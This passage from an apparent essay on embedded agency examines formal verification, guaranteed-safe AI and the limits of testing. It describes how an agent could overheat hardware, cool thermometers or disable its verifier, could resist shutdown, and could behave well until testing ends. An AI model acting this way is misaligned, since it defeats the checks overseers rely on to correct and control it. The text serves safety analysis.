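where $I$ is the information that the action $A$ carries about the next state $S'$, for the most informative way of choosing actions in state $s$. If the machine-room agent has four valve settings that reliably produce four different temperatures, its empowerment is 2 bits. After its processor fails, every action leads to the same state and its empowerment is zero. Avoiding death is thus a special case of preserving empowerment.

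Other agents can widen or narrow the agent's options. Over a long period, an agent may be able to do more with capable partners than alone, so it has a reason to keep them capable. Christov-Moore and colleagues go further and argue that the boundary of the self is flexible. The agent controls its own body only imperfectly, so it may come to treat a reliable partner as an extension of itself and look after the partner too.

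They cite two computer experiments in support. In one, an agent that maximises the variety of its future actions and states shared an environment with a pet. The agent gave up some of its own freedom of action to let the pet move around more, without any explicit instruction to help. But this happened when the pet's states were part of the agent's representation, so the pet's movements probably counted towards the variety the agent was maximising.

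The other experiment tests this more directly. Two agents each had to keep their internal state near a set point to survive. An agent that could only observe its partner's state did not help. It helped only when the researchers made the partner's distance from its set point part of the agent's own drive.

An agent can observe that its partner needs food and still not share. Suppose the agent tries to minimise its own distance from its set point plus $\lambda$ times its partner's. If sharing food increases its own distance by 1 and reduces its partner's by 3, the total changes by $1 - 3\lambda$, so the agent shares only if $\lambda$ is above one third. At $\lambda = 0$ it never shares, even if it can see that its partner is starving and could die itself.

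Christov-Moore and colleagues take the result as evidence that extending the boundary of the self helps care emerge. It is also evidence against the stronger claim that shared vulnerability produces care, because the agents were already vulnerable and care came from a term the researchers added. Designers could add a similar term for people's welfare to an agent that doesn't mind being switched off.

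Mortality can also limit what an agent learns, contrary to the argument's claim that it pushes agents towards rich models of the world that carry over to new situations. Ring and Orseau's survival agent shows that an agent trying to protect its code may stop exploring permanently.

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They think powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable ones may accept correction because they share people's priorities. They also expect mortal agents to be wary of irreversible actions. But by their definition, a terminal state is irreversible for the agent even if someone else can repair the agent, so it would also be wary of its own shutdown. Operators could save the agent's state and promise to restart it. If the agent believed them, a shutdown would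 be only a pause, but the agent would no longer be mortal in the sense the argument requires.

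## Do the methods used for ordinary software and current models still apply?

Engineers routinely save the state of ordinary software and restart it later. Their strictest method for keeping a program under control is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Such a proof relies on assumptions about the machine, and an agent that can act on its own hardware can make those assumptions false.

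### What a proof about a program establishes

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that manages memory and controls what other programs can access. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its 8,700 lines of C code follow its specification. The result has the form

$$\text{assumptions} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{behaviours}(\text{code}) \subseteq \text{behaviours}(\text{specification})$$

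If the proof's assumptions hold, the code can never do anything that the specification doesn't allow. This rules out whole classes of common bugs, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. The proof covers every input, including those an attacker would choose, and not just the ones somebody thought to test. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) reports that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

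seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof takes for granted. The main assumptions are:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, stays within its operating conditions, and nobody tampers with it.
- About 340 lines of low-level assembly code (for ARM processors) are correct.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, has loaded the kernel properly.
- No device that can write directly to memory, bypassing the processor, misbehaves.

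Suppose the operators run the machine-room agent on seL4 and deny it write access to the accounting program. If the assumptions hold, no request to the kernel will get the agent that access. But the agent can make the assumptions fail without asking the kernel for anything forbidden. It sets the coolant temperature, so it can push the processor outside its operating conditions, where a flipped bit might change the kernel's record of access rights. Its neural network probably runs on a graphics processor that writes directly to memory, and a faulty driver could overwrite the kernel. If the agent can open its own breaker, it can decide when the machine restarts and runs the boot code.

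The theorem would still be true in all these cases, but it would no longer describe the machine. seL4's developers acknowledge that their proof's predictions don't apply if a cosmic ray changes the memory. This is a minor concern for ordinary software, because cosmic rays don't depend on what the program does. Hardware faults in the machine room may depend on what the agent does, and an agent that learns from a score could learn to cause the faults that raise it.

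Verification of the software around an AI agent has the same limit. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves properties of the program that stands between a model and its tools, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's goals. The proof can cover a rule such as "never request a coolant temperature above 40 °C", because every request passes through the program, but it can't cover "never cause a disk to fail", which depends on what happens in the room after a request. It also leaves out timing and hardware behaviour, which the paper calls a standard limitation of all formal verification.

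### Extending proofs to physical systems

The obvious response is to include the hardware and its surroundings in the proof. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that this is the only path to controllable AI at or above human level, because even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible. They want powerful hardware to run only programs that come with a proof of their safety. An AI may write the program and the proof, but not the proof checker. Checking a proof is much easier than finding it, and one widely used checker has only 300 lines of code. Tegmark and Omohundro expect engineers to use neural networks to discover useful algorithms and then turn those algorithms into verified code, because a trained network is too messy to verify.

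Their argument that nothing weaker than proof is enough relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. This is right for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely. In a physical setting, a missing proof shows only that the axioms allow a violation. For example, if the axioms for the machine room didn't specify whether coolant can flow backwards through a pump, nobody could prove the racks safe, even if the real pump had a valve that prevented backflow.

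Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that much of the physical side of their proposal doesn't exist yet. Computer science mostly relies on substrate independence, the idea that engineers can describe how information is processed without describing the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this idea to locks, motors and other devices, which requires limits on how far each device can depart from its description. They also want proofs that sensors would detect every physically possible attack on the hardware that checks proofs. A device could erase its cryptographic keys when it detected tampering, so that an attacker couldn't use it, but the attacker could then disable it by triggering the tamper detection. The machine-room agent might be able to do so just by warming the rack.

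Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a broader and less absolute approach. A "guaranteed safe" system has three parts besides the AI itself:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
2. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

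In the machine room, the specification might require every rack to stay below 45 °C, and the world model would predict temperatures from valve settings. The verifier would check each plan before the agent carried it out. The approach allows world models ranging from a trained black-box simulator to a model that provably follows from the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues think that black-box simulators don't give strong enough guarantees.

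Their definition requires the world model to cover all potential effects that matter to the specification. For an embedded agent, these include effects on its own processor, the thermometers and the computer that runs the verifier. If the model covered only coolant and air, the verifier could approve a plan that kept the predicted temperatures low but disabled the verifier itself.

### Can anyone model enough of the world?

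Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about systems of symbols and that nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the software on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. This didn't guarantee that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer wouldn't fail because of a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis roughly 80 percent of the risk comes from sources other than software.

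Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof. It could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, so the proof would need to be accompanied by continuous physical inspection. This objection is stronger for embedded agents, because the agent might change the machine after inspectors have confirmed that it matches the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, accurate enough world models must be possible. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous AI needs only one plan that works, while a safety guarantee has to cover every plan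 the system might choose. An AI could also have an accurate world model that no one can audit.

They give a simple formula for the effect of errors in the model. Suppose the verifier proves a policy safe for $n$ steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. The real system then stays safe with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

If $\epsilon$ is 1 in 10,000 and the machine-room agent acts every five minutes, the guarantee is about 97 percent for one day and 42 percent for 30 days. Repeating the proof every morning doesn't improve the monthly figure unless somebody also corrects the model. The formula also needs a limit on $\epsilon$ that holds whatever the agent does. Engineers usually estimate a model's errors from normal operation, but an agent searching for high-scoring plans may find the conditions where the model is wrong.

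Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, answers Dickson directly in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The main reply is that a world model can be correct without being exact. Let $F(s,a)$ be the set of states that could really follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\hat F(s,a)$ the set that the model allows. The model is a sound overapproximation if

$$F(s,a) \subseteq \hat F(s,a)$$

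A plan that is safe for every state in the larger set is then safe in reality. Suppose the limit for a rack is 45 °C and the model predicts that it will end up between 28 and 38 °C. The exact temperature doesn't matter. But if the model can only narrow the range to 28–60 °C, the verifier has to reject the plan, even if the rack would have reached only 32 °C.

Overapproximation gives up some useful actions in return for safety. Ammann gives the example of a screening method that would stop a DNA synthesiser from making any virus able to enter human cells, but would also block some helpful gene therapies. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds considers such biological proofs far beyond current science, and compares what they need to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds supports verified software but doesn't think it can replace other work on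 AI safety.

A second layer of protection is a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler backup system if the two differ. In one such design, the verifier only has to show that the AI will stay in states from which the backup can recover for the next couple of steps. Such a system could control the machine room's coolant, provided that the monitor and the backup run on hardware that the agent can't overheat or switch off.

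In the discussion of Ammann's reply, a critic called it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. That objection remains mostly untested for complicated physical systems. The critic also argued that monitoring would be pointless if a real guarantee existed. This seems wrong, since the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring checks whether it is. Another commenter asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Ammann accepts limits of this kind and recommends the approach for areas that science understands well, such as electrical grids, but not for chatbots. By that standard, cooling is a good candidate, but the agent that controls it is much harder to model.

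### What has happened since 2025

Recent papers clarify the limits of formal safety proofs. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) proposes proving only that the probability of failure is low, because the time needed to verify a large network may grow exponentially with its size. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research priority but notes that they are hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn such models as they act and improve them when the world differs from the model. This would help when the machine room changes, but the agent would then influence the data on which its own safety proof depends.

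Two theorems limit what a general gatekeeper can certify as safe. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal system can certify all safe behaviours once their descriptions are complex enough, and *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about programs. A gatekeeper can still be safe if it rejects some harmless programs along with the harmful ones. The first paper suggests requiring a separate proof for each case, much as Tegmark and Omohundro proposed. A self-modifying agent would then have to submit a proof with every change, similar to a Gödel machine.

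The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme to test these ideas. The original 2024 plan was to show AI controlling real physical systems under mathematical guarantees. In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it would stop a competition for teams to build specialised AI for this work, because ordinary frontier models would probably soon have the necessary abilities. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the agency later cancelled a planned second round of physical applications and made cybersecurity the programme's main focus. One reason was that powerful AI with dangerous uses was becoming openly available, so demonstrating a safer way to deploy it would reduce less of the risk.

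The change of plan delays the demonstrations that could have answered Dickson, but it isn't evidence that proofs about physical systems fail. The plan is still to extend the programme's tools to physical systems as the tools mature, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. Ammann expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce and says that, as it does, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. For an embedded agent, those assumptions include the condition of its own hardware.

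### What testing takes for granted

Developers train current models, test them and release them if the results are good enough, without proving that they are safe. This approach relies on four assumptions, which mostly hold today because of how developers have arranged things.

The first assumption is that the weights stay fixed after release. Developers test one weights file and deploy that same file, and most models have no permission to overwrite it. The assumption fails for an agent with access to its weights and training software, such as Irregular's coding agent, which replaced the model it ran on. Developers could repeat their tests after each update, but if the tests take a month and the agent retrains itself every night, it will have replaced each version long before the results arrive. The agent's memory and instructions can also change while the weights stay the same.

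Training and testing also need accurate measurements. Today, a program usually computes the score on another machine that the model can't write to. For physical measurements, engineers often use several sensors. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components fail independently, each at most once in $n$ cases, both fail together at most once in $n^2$. Two thermometers that each give a false reading once in a thousand times would both do so only once in a million. But an agent that controls the airflow can cool both thermometers at once, so their failures are no longer independent and the second thermometer may add almost no protection. Decoupled approval can weaken the incentive to tamper with feedback, but it doesn't correct the readings of a corrupted thermometer.

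Software is easy to test repeatedly because developers can restart a model from the same state a thousand times and count how often it misbehaves. A machine room is harder to reset, because disks wear out, the agent remembers earlier tests, and the operators change how they work. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has travelled a million miles safely. Its record may stop being a good guide to its future safety if human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around it.

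Rare failures also take a long time to find. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* notes that physical AI systems often need failure rates below one in a million. To show this with 95 percent confidence, testers would need about 3 million independent trials without a failure. If each five-minute step counts as a trial, a single machine room would need more than 28 years to complete them. A simulator would be faster, but the result would again depend on a world model.

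Demski and Garrabrant use a simple example to explain why even a very long record of good behaviour may not be enough. Suppose a safe program prints only 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs print 1 for a long time before printing their first 0. Let $W_p$ be the number of 1s that program $p$ prints first. Among programs of length $L$ that do eventually print a 0, the longest wait is

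$$BB(L) = \max\{\,W_p : |p| = L,\ W_p < \infty\,\}$$

This is a version of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. In the worst case, testers who can't understand the code would have to see $BB(L)$ ones before they could trust a program of length $L$, and no computable rule could determine when they could stop.

This shows that a clean record can't rule out such a delay, although it doesn't show that trained networks typically contain one. Demski and Garrabrant worry about training that selects for these delays. A system with its own aims might behave well during testing to get released, then act differently once it recognises that testing is over. The failure could then come when it does the most damage. An embedded agent would have more ways to recognise a test, such as power use or temperatures that differ from those in normal operation.

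The last assumption is that people know the system's interface. A language model receives text or other data and produces an output, and the software around it determines which outputs become actions. Developers can log and restrict these actions. A tool that runs arbitrary code makes the interface much wider, because one permitted action can do almost anything the computer allows. Physical side effects, such as heat, widen it further. Layzell's circuits, for example, received radio signals through an unintended aerial. *Embedded Agency as a lens on LLM systems* expresses doubt that strong assurances are possible for language-model systems that nobody designed to be verifiable, or that such assurances would arrive in time even if they were possible.

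| Assumption | Ordinary software | Current models | Agents that can change their substrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware works as described | Safety margins and error correction cover most faults | The same, but wrong results are harder to recognise | The agent's actions can cause faults |
| The system stays fixed after release | Until someone installs an update | The weights usually do, but memory and instructions may change | Each version may alter the next |
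| Measurements are trustworthy | Tests compare outputs with a specification | Scores usually come from outside the model | The agent may alter sensors, logs or scores |
| Tests are repeatable | The same input usually gives the same result | Many runs from one saved state give a failure rate | A test may change both the agent and its surroundings |
| The interface is known | Documented inputs and outputs | Text, other data and a set of tools | Also heat, power use and wear |

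The last two columns overlap, since a current model with administrator access to its own servers belongs in both. Operators can move a system to a column further left by taking away its access. If the machine-room agent ran in a separate building and could only send valve settings, most of the problems in the last column would shrink, though it could still lower a thermometer's reading by cooling the air around it.

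### Does embeddedness need a theory of its own?

If operators can solve much of the problem by restricting access, it is less clear why anyone needs a theory of embedded agents. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have argued for one since before language models became capable agents. Demski and Garrabrant think that researchers' basic concepts of agency are wrong because they stop working once the agent is part of its world. Contrary to common misunderstandings, they don't predict that an AI will cause a disaster because it is bad at imagining what would happen if it took a ten-dollar bill, and they don't expect future systems to be written in formal logic.

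Demski and Garrabrant regard the dualistic model as an approximation that gets worse as AI systems become smarter. Developers who rely on it may build a powerful system whose internal properties they can't analyse and whose behaviour they can't predict, and then have to fall back on trial and error. Demski and Garrabrant compare their own work to science and most alignment research to engineering, so they don't try to connect each puzzle to a particular failure. They also doubt that building more capable systems will clear up the confusion. Evolution produced human brains without a theory of agency, which shows that a search can create capable agents without one. But the example is less reassuring about safety, because humans want many things besides passing on their genes.

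The best-known criticism comes from Richard Ngo, who in 2018 described a mindset called "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality* summarises this mindset as thinking of intelligence as more like momentum than like biological fitness. Momentum has a simple definition and obeys exact laws, while fitness, though also a useful idea, depends on countless details of an organism's body and surroundings. If intelligence is like fitness, a theory of ideal agents may reveal little about a trained network. Ngo later preferred to frame the disagreement as one about how much we can learn from the limit of arbitrarily high intelligence about the particular AI systems that might be dangerous.

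The work on self-modification is a good test of this criticism. Tětek and colleagues showed that the reassuring theorem about realistic agents doesn't carry over to agents that fall slightly short of perfect. The ideal case was a poor guide to an almost ideal one, which fits Ngo's argument, but they needed the same kind of theory to discover this.

Some defenders rejected Ngo's framing. One wrote that giving up realism about rationality wouldn't much change their view of how important MIRI's research is. A critic objected, more practically, that developers may soon build powerful AI without any such theory. The danger would then be AI that works well enough to deploy but still leads to catastrophe, and the critic would be surprised if embedded-agency research influenced development in time. I find this more persuasive than the general argument about momentum and fitness, because even a correct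 theory won't help if it comes too late.

The debate has continued since language models became the leading AI systems. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, prompted a long discussion about what kind of subject this research is. One participant argued that earlier work had made three assumptions that turned out to be false of language models:

- An agent's way of making decisions is separate from its model of the world.
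- The decision-making part is short and simple enough for people to understand.
- As systems become more powerful, this part approaches an ideal decision theory.

In a language model, a single network does both jobs, and nobody has found a compact decision rule inside it. The participant compared the field to string theory, which studies particles at energies no experiment can reach. A defender replied that the field aims to explain agency in general and to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and the participant asked to see those predictions.

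*We are confused about agency* questions whether its title is true. Its author works closely with the research community that uses the phrase, and describes it as a common signal of membership. People usually offer it as a reason to delay AI until certain mathematical work is finished. One defender of the claim said that the main existing theory, in which agents maximise expected utility, has enough anomalies to suggest that a much better theory is waiting to be found, as physics did before Einstein. Another participant in the debate answered that the existing theory works well for ideal agents, and saw no reason to expect one elegant theory of agents with limited resources. Different theories might explain different aspects of them.

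Ngo has since changed position and now endorses something very close to the realism about rationality that the 2018 essay criticised. Ngo also thinks researchers should treat even sociology and ethics more like physics.

Wyeth and Hutter's 2025 results on joint AIXI advance the theory, but the agent they study is uncomputable, so the results don't predict anything about trainable networks.

Two other cases come closer to what the critics asked for. Decoupled approval began as a theoretical remedy for reward tampering and later reduced tampering in trained networks. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian theory grew out of research on embedded agents, and Ammann suggests using its sets of probability distributions in world models for guaranteed safe AI. Each case uses one mathematical idea and leaves out most of the theory. Ammann says that guaranteed safe AI isn't an attempt to solve agent foundations.
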